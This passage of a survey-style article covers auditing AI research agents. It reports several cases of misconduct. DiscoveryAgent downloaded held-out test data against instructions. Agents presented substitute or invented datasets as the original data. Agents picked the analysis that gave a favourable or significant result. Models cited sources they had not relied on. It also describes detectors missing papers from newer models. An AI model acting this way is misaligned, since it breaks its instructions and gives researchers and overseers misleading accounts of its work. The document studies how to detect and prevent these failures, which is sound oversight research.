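- They had lowered the rate at which Kosmos's program confused two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. The correct value was in the output of a notebook and not in the main results table, and 5 of 9 auditors found it.
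- They had inflated the coding agent's scores on rare types of star. Two of 9 auditors missed this, because several summaries mixed figures from different versions of the program.
- They had deleted a warning that the coding agent had used the same validation data to choose its program and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion, since the evidence was scattered over separate experiments.

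The deleted warning is the most worrying of these because it affects how much readers should trust the scores, and the remaining numbers are all correct.

DiscoveryAgent's developers designed the record, altered the claims and ran the test, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Queen and colleagues state that they kept the auditor's software the same, but they also describe using their own audit agent on DiscoveryAgent's record and a coding agent on the other two, so it is unclear how similar the auditors were. They did check that differences in the type and difficulty of the altered claims do not explain the result.

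An F1 of 0.965 also does not mean the auditor could find 96% of the flaws in a real project. Each altered claim contradicted something in the record, so the auditor had to find the right entry and compare the two. The flaws that Luo and colleagues studied are harder to detect, because every number in the paper may match the logs and the auditor has to judge whether a choice was legitimate. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that even auditors with complete transcripts have trouble detecting deliberately planted flaws.

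Researchers could test auditors on a wider range of work if more records were public. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* contains 558 complete agent runs on 124 scientific tasks, with the agent's reasoning, tool calls, errors and stated confidence at each step.

### A trial with eight people

Queen and colleagues also tested whether the record helps human auditors. They generated a paper from an early stage of DiscoveryAgent's work on ProteinGym, a benchmark for predicting how mutations affect proteins, and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight people had an hour each to find errors. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the full record and an audit agent that could answer questions about it.

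| | Paper and code | Paper, code, record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The abstract sums this up as 14 times as many valid errors, which makes the result sound more precise than it is. The four people with only the paper and code found one inserted error between them, an average of 0.25. If they had found two, the ratio would have been 7.

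The trial also combines the effect of the record with the effect of the audit agent. A person can't read a long log in an hour, so the agent may have mattered as much as the record. An audit agent with access to the paper and code might have helped the other four people too. Some inserted errors may have contradicted only the logs, which would have made them impossible for those four to find. Findings that matched no inserted error may still be correct, because the research agent's work may have contained real faults. With so few people, the trial only suggests that the record and audit agent together help a lot.

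Two of the sessions show how a participant and the audit agent can work together. In one, the participant asked the agent to check the methods, and it found that the paper stated a different numerical precision from the one in the code. In the other, the agent reported a statistical inconsistency that did not exist, then withdrew the objection after the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper.

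### Faults that are both actions and defects in a claim

The record of the same ProteinGym project also contained a serious fault that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent was using stored predictions of mutation effects, and an audit agent traced them to a download of the benchmark's held-out test data, which DiscoveryAgent had been instructed to avoid. Queen and colleagues identified the round when the download happened, restored the project to the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds. Further audits found no test data in the final model, which still ranked third of 113 methods. Kosmos had also retrieved labels and scores from the internet during its run on this benchmark, and the researchers excluded it from the comparison.

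Downloading the test data was a faulty action that also undermined a claim. Two of the faults that Luo and colleagues found also undermined claims.

| What the record showed | Fault in the action | Defect in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent downloaded held-out test data and used it | It broke an instruction | The score doesn't measure performance on unseen data |
| AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory used part of the dataset or made up a new one | They departed from the task, which supplied a full dataset | The score belongs to different data from those the paper describes |
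| Both agents chose between experiments by their test scores | They used the test data for a decision that should rest on validation data | The score is the best of several tries, so it is probably too high |

The two defects need different evidence and different remedies. An overseer needs the instruction and one line of the log to show that the download was forbidden, but an auditor has to trace the data from the download to the final program to show that the download invalidated the score. If DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the file and never opened it, it would still have broken its instruction, but its score would have been sound.

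A paper based on a smaller or invented dataset can still make a supported, though weaker, claim if it discloses the substitution. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's log for one synthetic dataset was to speed up training or prototyping, which an overseer might well have accepted. The fault became serious when the paper presented the result as if it came from the original data. Watching for forbidden actions is least likely to catch the selection bias, because the agents were working as designed.

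Some faults in the record affect only the claim and involve no forbidden or suspicious action. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes beginning with "CD" counted as one family. Those names don't indicate common descent, and the mistake compromised the conclusion of that round. A reader who saw "paralogs" in a report would have assumed a standard definition. The audit agent learned how DiscoveryAgent had defined the term only by examining its analysis.

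### What the text alone can reveal

Readers and reviewers often have only the paper, and they can still find contradictions in it. But AI reviewers, which relied mostly on the text, missed most of the fabricated claims that FabScore detected. Luo and colleagues also point to SPOT, a 2025 benchmark on which language models struggled to find errors in scientific manuscripts. Today's models may do better, but without the logs they still can't check whether the reported numbers match them.

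An auditor can instead look for statistical signs that a paper's results were invented. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) try to detect such papers from their tables. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers in the style of recent research on language processing, without running any experiments, and compared them with 1,012 human-written papers.

Their method relies on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the text consists of *n* tokens (words, parts of words or digits) and the model gives each token *xᵢ* the probability *p*(*xᵢ*) after reading the ones before it, then:

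Perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ*))

The program calculates this twice for each table, once for the headings and row labels and once for the digits. The main signal is the difference:

*d* = perplexity of the digits − perplexity of the words

Mismatch = sign(*d*) × log(1 + |*d*|)

A language model can imitate the usual headings of a results table more easily than the numbers that real experiments produce, so invented tables tend to have ordinary headings but unusual digits. Their values also repeat more often and form neater sequences. In real tables, the differences between neighbouring values are more often consistent with each other, as when one row reports an improvement over another. A classifier combines these signals into one score per paper.

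Huang and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the program gives a random invented paper a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. Because false accusations are harmful, they also set a threshold meant to flag only 5% of the human papers.

| | Invented papers by GPT-4o | Invented papers by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.987 | 0.883 |
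| Invented papers caught | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| Human papers flagged | 5.4% | 5.4% |

The classifier was trained on papers by GPT-4o and lost most of its usefulness on papers by a newer model. If 100 of 1,000 papers came from GPT-5.2, it would catch 22 of them and wrongly flag 49 genuine ones. The loss was much larger among the most suspicious papers than the modest fall in AUROC suggests, and an auditor who can tolerate few false alarms depends on those papers. Three doctoral students who judged 50 separate tables scored 0.66, so people do not reliably notice these signs by eye.

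The program may also be partly recognising machine-written tables rather than invented numbers, because a language model wrote all the invented papers and people wrote all the genuine ones. The test included no papers by agents that had run real experiments, so it gives little evidence about whether the program can catch a common fault in agents' papers, a real number taken from the wrong run. Such a number should look natural. Huang and colleagues recommend using the program only to choose which papers to examine by hand, and warn against treating its output as evidence of misconduct.

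An auditor who has the code but no test results is in a similar position. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), language models checked programs from SciCode, a benchmark of research problems from 16 scientific subfields. The models saw the code and a written description of what it should do, but not the numerical tests that decide whether it is correct. Of the 81 defective programs, 7 went undetected in all sixteen readings in one version of the experiment, and 19 did in the other.

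Two raters examined the programs that had escaped and concluded that, for 4 of the 7 and 13 of the 19, the description did not settle what the correct code would be. Some of these programs may not be wrong, because experts have found contradictory descriptions and overly strict tests in SciCode. A more capable auditor would not solve this problem, since two careful readers could interpret the same description differently and each be right about the code they expected.

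## Can an audit detect a conclusion chosen from many defensible analyses?

An audit of the reported analysis alone usually can't detect whether the conclusion was selected this way, because the analysis may contain no error. An auditor can learn more by comparing the result with other defensible analyses of the same data, or by rerunning the agent to see when it makes the same choice. Committing to an analysis before the agent sees the data is more reliable than either, but isn't always possible.

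### One reported result out of many

*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) gives the example of a company that offers an annual plan to randomly chosen users and wants to know whether this lowers the cost of winning customers. An analyst with an AI assistant first compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. The cost is 4.2% lower for the group that got the offer, with a p-value of 0.12. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the offer had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The analyst then tries three more analyses and reports the most favourable of the four.

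Each of the four analyses may be a reasonable way to answer the question. But if the offer had no effect and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. With 100 analyses, it would be 99.4%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chances are lower, but still well above 5%.

Selective analysis means running several defensible analyses and reporting the one with the preferred conclusion. The data are real, the code matches the description, and the conclusion follows from the result shown. This differs from the case Alizadeh and colleagues studied, in which an agent's verdict changed while its estimates stayed almost the same. There is also little for action oversight to flag, since trying a second regression is permitted and often good practice. Human analysts have always been able to select results this way, but an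 agent can do it in minutes. According to *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, AI-assisted analysis also leaves no record of the discarded attempts unless the analyst sets one up.

Selecting among analyses can improve an agent's score on a reproduction test. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) used prompts that invited agents to search for analyses close to the published result and presented the search as a robustness check. Codex's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, and Claude Code's from 93.4% to 94.1%. An auditor who checks only whether a number matches the published one would count the selected analyses as better work.

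### Agents with opposite beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a stated belief is enough to produce selective analysis. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree and wrote two opposing beliefs about each.

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | Surveys in 46 countries, 1985–2016 | Against or in favour of immigration |
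| Does coffee affect health? | A US health survey | Coffee is harmful or beneficial |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | A survey of about 51,000 US high-school students | Believer or sceptic |
| Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 people in a microbiome project | Believer or sceptic |

Twenty agents worked on each question with each belief, which gave 160 reports. Every agent ran on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could look back at all its earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 models as its main finding.

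The prompts told the agents to analyse the data rigorously, and none specified a result to reach. But they also told the agents with assigned beliefs to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible, and to recall their perspective at the start of every round.

On all four questions, the reported findings leaned towards the assigned belief. For immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same surveys. The comparison used the estimated change in welfare support when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Estimates from human teams on the two sides of the immigration debate differed by 2.8 percentage points on average, and the agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap.

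The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship with welfare support. The agents' results still differed by 0.8 points in the direction of their beliefs. This gap can't reflect a fact about immigration, so it must have come from the agents' choices. A single shuffled dataset still contains accidental patterns, and agents with different beliefs evidently found different ones.

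The gap was much larger when measured by statistical significance. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±2 count as significant. The paper puts the difference in z-statistic between the two groups of agents at 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026, *Inference After Coding Agents*) read only 4.2 from the original paper's chart, which is still seven times the human figure.

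### Why reviewers passed the reports

Miao and colleagues had a different model, GPT-5.4, check each report for major methodological errors. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the comparisons above include only those. Another agent had already repaired faulty statistical inference, so the pass rate describes the reports after those repairs.

Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report. They didn't know that an AI had written the analyses or which belief it had been assigned. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 reports (78%).

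The reviewers often disagreed. Their average agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance like κ but is more reliable when most items pass. Individual reviewers passed 69% of the analyses on average. These figures imply that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time, while two people passing 69% at random would do so 57% of the time. Three such people would pass 77% of the analyses by majority vote, close to the observed 78%. The observed figure is therefore weak evidence that the analyses were sound.

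The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, with an AC1 of 0.52. The usual formula for AC1 then implies that it passed five of the nine analyses the majority had rejected.

Better reviewers would still have missed the selection, because the reviewers received a summary of only one analysis, covering its outcome, sample, control variables, model and standard errors. Even if they had judged the summary perfectly, they could not have known how the agent chose that one without seeing the other 99 analyses.

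### How the bias entered

Because the agents logged every model they fitted, Miao and colleagues could trace how the two sides' results diverged. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same average results. The gap widened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, which the researchers call exploration, and again when the agent chose its main finding, which they call selection. Both steps contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

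For example, an analyst exploring ways to measure immigration can use the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (recent net migration). Both are defensible, but models based on flows were much more likely to show that immigration raises support for welfare, while models based on stocks usually showed that it lowers support. The odds that a model used flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. In their notes, anti-immigration agents treated negative estimates as evidence of harm, while pro-immigration agents treated similar estimates as a statistical artefact that needed more controls.

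An auditor with the full log can check for selection by comparing the chosen model with the 99 rejected ones. Exploration is harder to catch, because each new model is a reasonable response to the last set of results. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared agents with opposing beliefs, and an auditor normally has just one agent's log.

The finding about stated beliefs may already be out of date. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got a similar result with Sonnet 4.6: 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its belief. But another of their experiments shows that newer agents still select heavily when a user asks for something striking.

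### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the defensible analyses of the same data. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers other data that chance might have produced. An m-value keeps the data fixed and considers other analyses that a researcher might have chosen:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ the reported one) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ the reported one)

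Suppose an auditor has 1,000 acceptable analyses, and 15 of them (1.5%) give a result at least as high as the reported one. A far larger share give a result at least as low. m is twice the smaller share, so m = 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. Doubling makes the measure two-sided, because an unusually low result would have been just as suspicious.

The estimate is imprecise because only 15 analyses fall in the tail. If the 1,000 analyses were independent, the standard error would be 2 × √(0.015 × 0.985 / 1,000), or about 0.008, so the true value could easily lie between 0.015 and 0.045. The uncertainty is larger than this because analyses from the same agent run resemble each other. Miao and colleagues therefore estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

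To collect the analyses, they use a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes several researcher profiles for the question, with opposing beliefs and a neutral one.
2. Agents with each profile analyse the data many times and log every model they fit.
3. A reviewing model removes analyses with major errors.
4. The auditor counts how many of the remaining results are at least as extreme as the reported one.

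For the immigration question, 60 agents, 20 with each of three profiles, produced about 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 remained after the checks. Each agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so all 60 cost about $100. An auditor can use the same set of analyses for every report on that question and dataset.

The estimated effect was negative in 71% of the remaining analyses, and the middle 95% of z-statistics ranged from −5.3 to 2.9. A researcher could therefore find either a highly significant negative effect or a significant positive one without making an error that the reviewing model would catch.

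Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If those had been random draws from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. One team reported a z-statistic of −12.2, which had an m-value of 0.03, meaning that about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as strongly negative.

The researchers consider this excess consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it could have other causes. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. Agents had also corrected the statistical inference in the AI analyses but not in the human ones, so a human team that underestimated its standard errors would get an extreme z-statistic without selective reporting.

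### The m-value depends on the comparison set

There is no natural list of all defensible analyses, so someone has to decide which ones to include and how much weight to give each kind. These choices can change the m-value even when the report and the data stay the same. In the example with 1,000 analyses, suppose the auditor adds 500 from agents that strongly favour a high result, and 60 of these give a result at least as high as the reported one. The tail then contains 75 of 1,500 analyses, or 5%, and the m-value rises from 0.03 to 0.10.

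The range of analyses also depends on the agents' instructions. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice, such as the outcome, the sample and the control variables. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) contrasts this with a study by Bertran and colleagues, who gave their agents more freedom. About a third of the 1,120 items recovered from those agents' analyses did not fit the researchers' fixed list of options, so a set of analyses that varies only a fixed list of choices may leave out much of what analysts would do.

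The choice of model seems to matter less. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the comparison set with Codex and GPT-5.4, the m-value fell on the same side of 0.05 in both sets for 93% of the human analyses. But both sets came from the same instructions, so this agreement doesn't show that the instructions were right. An m-value is hard to interpret unless the auditor also publishes the profiles, prompts and review rules behind it.

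### Unusual results and biased ones

A small m-value shows that a result is unusual among the analyses in the comparison set, but not why. If 100 honest researchers each chose a defensible analysis at random, about five would get an m-value below 0.05. An unusual analysis may also be the best one. A researcher who knows that a survey changed its wording halfway through might drop the later years, while most agents keep them.

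*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which uses agents to re-examine published research, describes a paper whose result reached significance under only one of several ways of constructing the sample, the one the paper used. The pattern looks suspicious, but the study does not call it selective reporting, because the paper's researchers may have had good reasons that they did not write down, or reviewers may have asked for the change.

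Results that depend on the choice of analysis are also very common. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used agents to re-examine 324 finance papers. For each paper, an agent listed the defensible options for the most important choices and fixed the set of combinations before any agent estimated an alternative, so the results could not influence the list. For claims of a positive or negative effect, an average of 68% of the combinations kept the published sign, but only 25% kept it with a p-value below 0.10.

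Among the claims that the agents could reproduce, the result held in 81% of cases under the paper's own analysis, 64% with one choice changed, and 47% with three or more changed. Selective reporting would produce such a decline, but so would careful choices that suited the question better than the alternatives. Gao and Xiao warn that a true effect can lose significance when an alternative adds noise or measures something different, so a credible study's result need not hold under every combination of choices.

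A large m-value doesn't rule out cherry-picking either. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines a related problem, in which someone chooses flattering explanations of a model's decisions. Ordinary variation between runs was larger than the effect of the selection, so the chosen explanations often lay near the centre of the normal range, where an auditor looking for outliers would have missed them.

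Mapping the alternative analyses can also help a dishonest researcher. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), a study of how readers respond to the analyses an agent did not pursue, warns that a set of AI-generated analyses gives such a researcher more results to choose from. The map is more trustworthy evidence if the auditor, rather than the agent under audit, decides what it includes.

### Rerunning the agent on altered data

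Gunsilius and colleagues test for selection by changing the data instead of the analysis. If an agent chose its analysis for good reasons that don't depend on the result, it should make the same choice about as often when the result is weak. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the code of the reported analysis on many random portions of the data, and sort the portions by whether the p-value is at least as low as the reported one.
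2. Restart the agent with its original prompt on portions of both kinds.
3. Count how often it chooses the same analysis again.

If *p* is the reported p-value, *a* the share of reruns on favourable portions in which the agent repeats its choice, and *b* the same share on unfavourable portions, then:

Corrected p-value = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

They tried this on the immigration surveys with GPT-6-Luna. The prompt came from a fictional researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to open a briefing with the most compelling finding. The agent tested six welfare questions, got a negative estimate for all six, and reported the clearest one, on support for the unemployed (p = 0.0123). In the reruns, it repeated this choice on 79 of 500 favourable portions (15.8%), compared with 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). The corrected p-value is 0.030, which is still significant.

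The agent had clearly favoured significant results, even though the finding was unwelcome to its imaginary user. The m-value of the same result was 0.23, so comparing it with other analyses would not have made an auditor suspicious. The two methods measure different things, and an auditor can't substitute one for the other.

The effect of selection was far larger in an experiment with simulated data. Gunsilius and colleagues invented a job programme that had no effect on anything. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the sample and the model. Without selection, about 5% of the findings should have been significant.

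| Model | Reports with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

For GPT-6-Luna, the correction reduced the 98% to 5.1%, but it needed 640 reruns per finding and missed some real effects. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, and the corrected test only 50% of the time.

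The method also assumes that the agent describes its analysis truthfully and that its code matches the description. An auditor can't take that for granted, because the methods described in agent-written papers often differ from the code. Reruns can't show whether a human user kept changing the prompt until a good result appeared.

An auditor could have caught part of the problem by comparing each report's headline with the rest of the report. Three of the four models (all except Luna) nearly always mentioned that they had run many tests and gave a p-value corrected for this. But no model ever gave the corrected value as its main result, and only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant finding included it in the opening. An auditor can't catch the problem this way if the agent leaves its other tests out of the report.

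### False positives from repeated search

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, tested agents with much less freedom. The agents analysed randomised experiments in which the outcome and the participants were fixed, and could change only how the analysis adjusted for differences between participants that existed before the experiment, such as how much each customer used to buy. A good adjustment makes the estimate more precise without biasing it.

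The experiments were built from real databases, and the treatment had no effect, so every significant result was a false positive. Eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments. They had ten rounds to improve the adjustment, saw the estimate and p-value after each attempt, and then told an imaginary product team whether the effect was significant.

| Procedure | False positives, by model | All models together |
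|---|---|---|
| Search and report on the same data | 9.6–12.5% | 11.1% |
| Fix each analysis before new data arrive | 5.4–7.9% | 6.8% |
| Use the first analysis, with no search | – | 7.5% |

Searching on the same data raised the rate by between three and four percentage points from the 7.5% for the first analysis, and fixing the analysis in advance removed the increase. The rate after the search was also roughly double the 5% it should have been, but 7.5% is the fairer baseline because it comes from the same experiments.

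He and colleagues call their remedy Lock Before Reveal. It divides the participants into ten batches and hides the treatment assignments and outcomes. The agent commits to an analysis for the first batch, the software reveals that batch's assignments and outcomes, and the result goes permanently into the final estimate. The agent may then use what it has learned to improve the analysis of the second batch, but it can't change the first.

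This rule lowers the false-positive rate because of the order of events. When the researchers applied every analysis the agents had proposed under the rule to the complete data and reported the most significant result, the rate rose back to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

The usual safe alternative is to set aside some data for the search and use the rest for the estimate. With three of the ten batches set aside, the confidence intervals were 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment. A fuller version of the Lock Before Reveal agent used every batch in the estimate, and its intervals were 13% to 17% narrower, so honest analysis doesn't have to reduce precision. But the rule suits only experiments in which the software can withhold outcomes and the method of assigning participants to treatment is known, so it can't repair an analysis of a public dataset that the agent has already explored.

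### Preregistration for agents

Lock Before Reveal is a form of preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data. An auditor can compare the report with the preregistered plan to check whether the agent ran the planned analysis, reported all the planned outcomes and labelled any additions as exploratory.

Preregistration protects against selective analysis only if the data are unavailable when the researcher commits to the plan. With an existing dataset, a user could have an agent try 100 analyses and then preregister the best one. The timestamp would be genuine, and the later run would follow the plan exactly. To rule this out, an auditor would need the agent's earlier logs or proof that it had no access to the data before preregistration.

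The same difficulty arises when researchers use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of documents. They can rerun the model with different prompts until the classifications support their claim. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers preregister their prompts and settings, then run the study on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that they can't tune the prompts to the model they use.

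The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which the researchers treated as entirely human-written. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the second day half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) on the first task and 32 of 44 (72.7%) on the second. In the researchers' preregistered test, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

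Chance could explain much of the result on food diaries. A false effect meant that a model chose the second day at least 53 times out of 100, and a fair coin would come up heads that often about 31% of the time. A lucky result would therefore fail to recur in about 69% of repeats, close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues observed. The protocol is still useful because selective analysis exploits lucky results. But more than a quarter of the false effects survived, so a preregistered result from the next model is far from a guarantee that an effect is real. Researchers would have waited about two weeks on average for the next model.

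Preregistration also makes research agents less useful. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a fully specified prompt would prevent the selection they measured, but it would also stop the agent from adapting its analysis to what it finds. An agent could instead explore one dataset freely, then commit to a single test and run it on fresh data.

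## Are the cited sources and stated reasons the ones the agent relied on?

Agents don't always rely on the sources they cite or the reasons they state, and an ordinary claim audit can't detect when they don't. In controlled tests on fairly small language models, between 1% and 16% of the claims came from the model's memory even though it had been given sources. Models have also written plausible reasons for choices they had made on other grounds. Researchers have mostly run these tests on short questions, so the rates for long research projects are unknown.

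### How a claim from memory gets a correct citation

Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Germany and supplies a document that contains the answer. The model writes "Berlin" and cites the document. The citation is correct because the document supports the claim. But the model could also have answered from its training alone. It may have produced "Berlin" that way and then cited the document because it matched, and the text would look the same.

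Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use this example to distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from retrieved documents. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the source also causally influenced the claim. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then looks for a source that fits. A claim audit would catch the error if the model had cited a document about Berlin's nightlife, but it would not catch a post-rationalised citation to a document that supports the claim.

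Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so they cite sources they didn't use to write it. Repairing citations can have the same effect. Goo and colleagues built a program that looks for a better source when a citation fails. One agent had written that certain attacks "are used to identify sensitive information leakage", but the passage it cited was only about training on sensitive data. The program found another of the agent's passages that did support the sentence, moved the citation there and left the sentence unchanged. Readers can now check the claim, but they can't tell from the new citation which passage the agent used, if any.

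### Planting words in the wrong source

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation with Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and recorded the answers. They then added a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. A model that cites passages for their content should ignore the added phrase.

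| Passage that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The test shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a source. It doesn't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, because the model's original citation, before anyone added those words, may still have been faithful.

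The experiment also had no control condition to show how often the model would have cited the passage without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* with a control and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

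When the extra words went into a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set of web questions. Without the extra words, the rate was zero. Khan and Bhuyan put the Wikipedia figure at roughly one in seven, but their counts (145 of 1,123) are closer to one in eight.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers had selected these passages for that reason, so every answer cited them before planting. After planting, 79% to 90% of the answers cited them somewhere, which could be mistaken for an effect of planting without the control. An auditor who changes an input and counts how often the output shows the suspected behavior needs the same count for the unchanged input.

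Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two had about the same rate of moved citations as the original model, and the third was slightly worse. The test could reliably detect differences of about seven percentage points, so a small improvement is possible but a large one is unlikely. Khan and Bhuyan had switched off the agents' own searching to give every model the same passages, so the test did not measure how the agents choose sources.

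### Changing a fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested reliance more directly. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and its sources, replaced it with a false one throughout the sources, and asked again. A model that gave the false number had followed the sources, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory. When the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model followed them despite the absurdity and wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. But the same model kept 1037 as the start of the Seljuk Empire while citing two passages that now gave 1866.

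| Model | Claims from memory | Claims from memory that had a citation | Claims from the sources that had a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited sources about equally often whether or not they had used them, so a reader can't tell from a citation whether the model used the source. Within the Qwen family, the share of claims from memory mostly rose with size, presumably because larger models know more. It isn't safe to extrapolate from a 14-billion-parameter model to the far larger models that run today's research agents.

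The rates depend heavily on how much the researchers changed the fact. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years (the setting in the table) and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model is right to reject an impossible date, so Abbas and colleagues say the test measures resistance to contradicting evidence more than the origin of a claim in general. The two-to-five-year change is probably the fairest test.

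An early version of the experiment also left the original date in the passages' titles, where the model could still read it. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

In about a quarter of its answers, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number but objected that the source looked wrong. One answer dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, as the passages did, and warned that this could be an error. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the sources, although they fit neither of the two outcomes the test expects. Answering this way may be the best behaviour for a research agent, because the reader learns both what the source contains and why to doubt it.

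### Can an auditor detect the difference without rerunning the model?

Abbas and colleagues also looked for a way to identify claims made from memory that doesn't require changing the sources and asking again. They tried entailment models, which check whether a source supports a claim, but these did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues conclude that support checks inherently cannot detect the problem, because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer.

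The argument is sound for ordinary reports, in which source and memory agree, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it because the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the number in the claim, so a careful judge should have rejected them all. The entailment model used as the judge instead gave them a higher average support score (0.329) than the claims that matched their sources (0.214). This result reflects the judge's failure to detect plainly wrong numbers.

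The best signals compared how confident the model was in the disputed number with and without the sources. They reached an average AUROC of 0.79, but they mainly detect whether the model already knew the fact, and a model that knows a fact may still rely on the source for it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without sources for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered source for 191 of them. When Abbas and colleagues used the signals to flag suspicious citations, they found that for every model, more than half of the flags were wrong.

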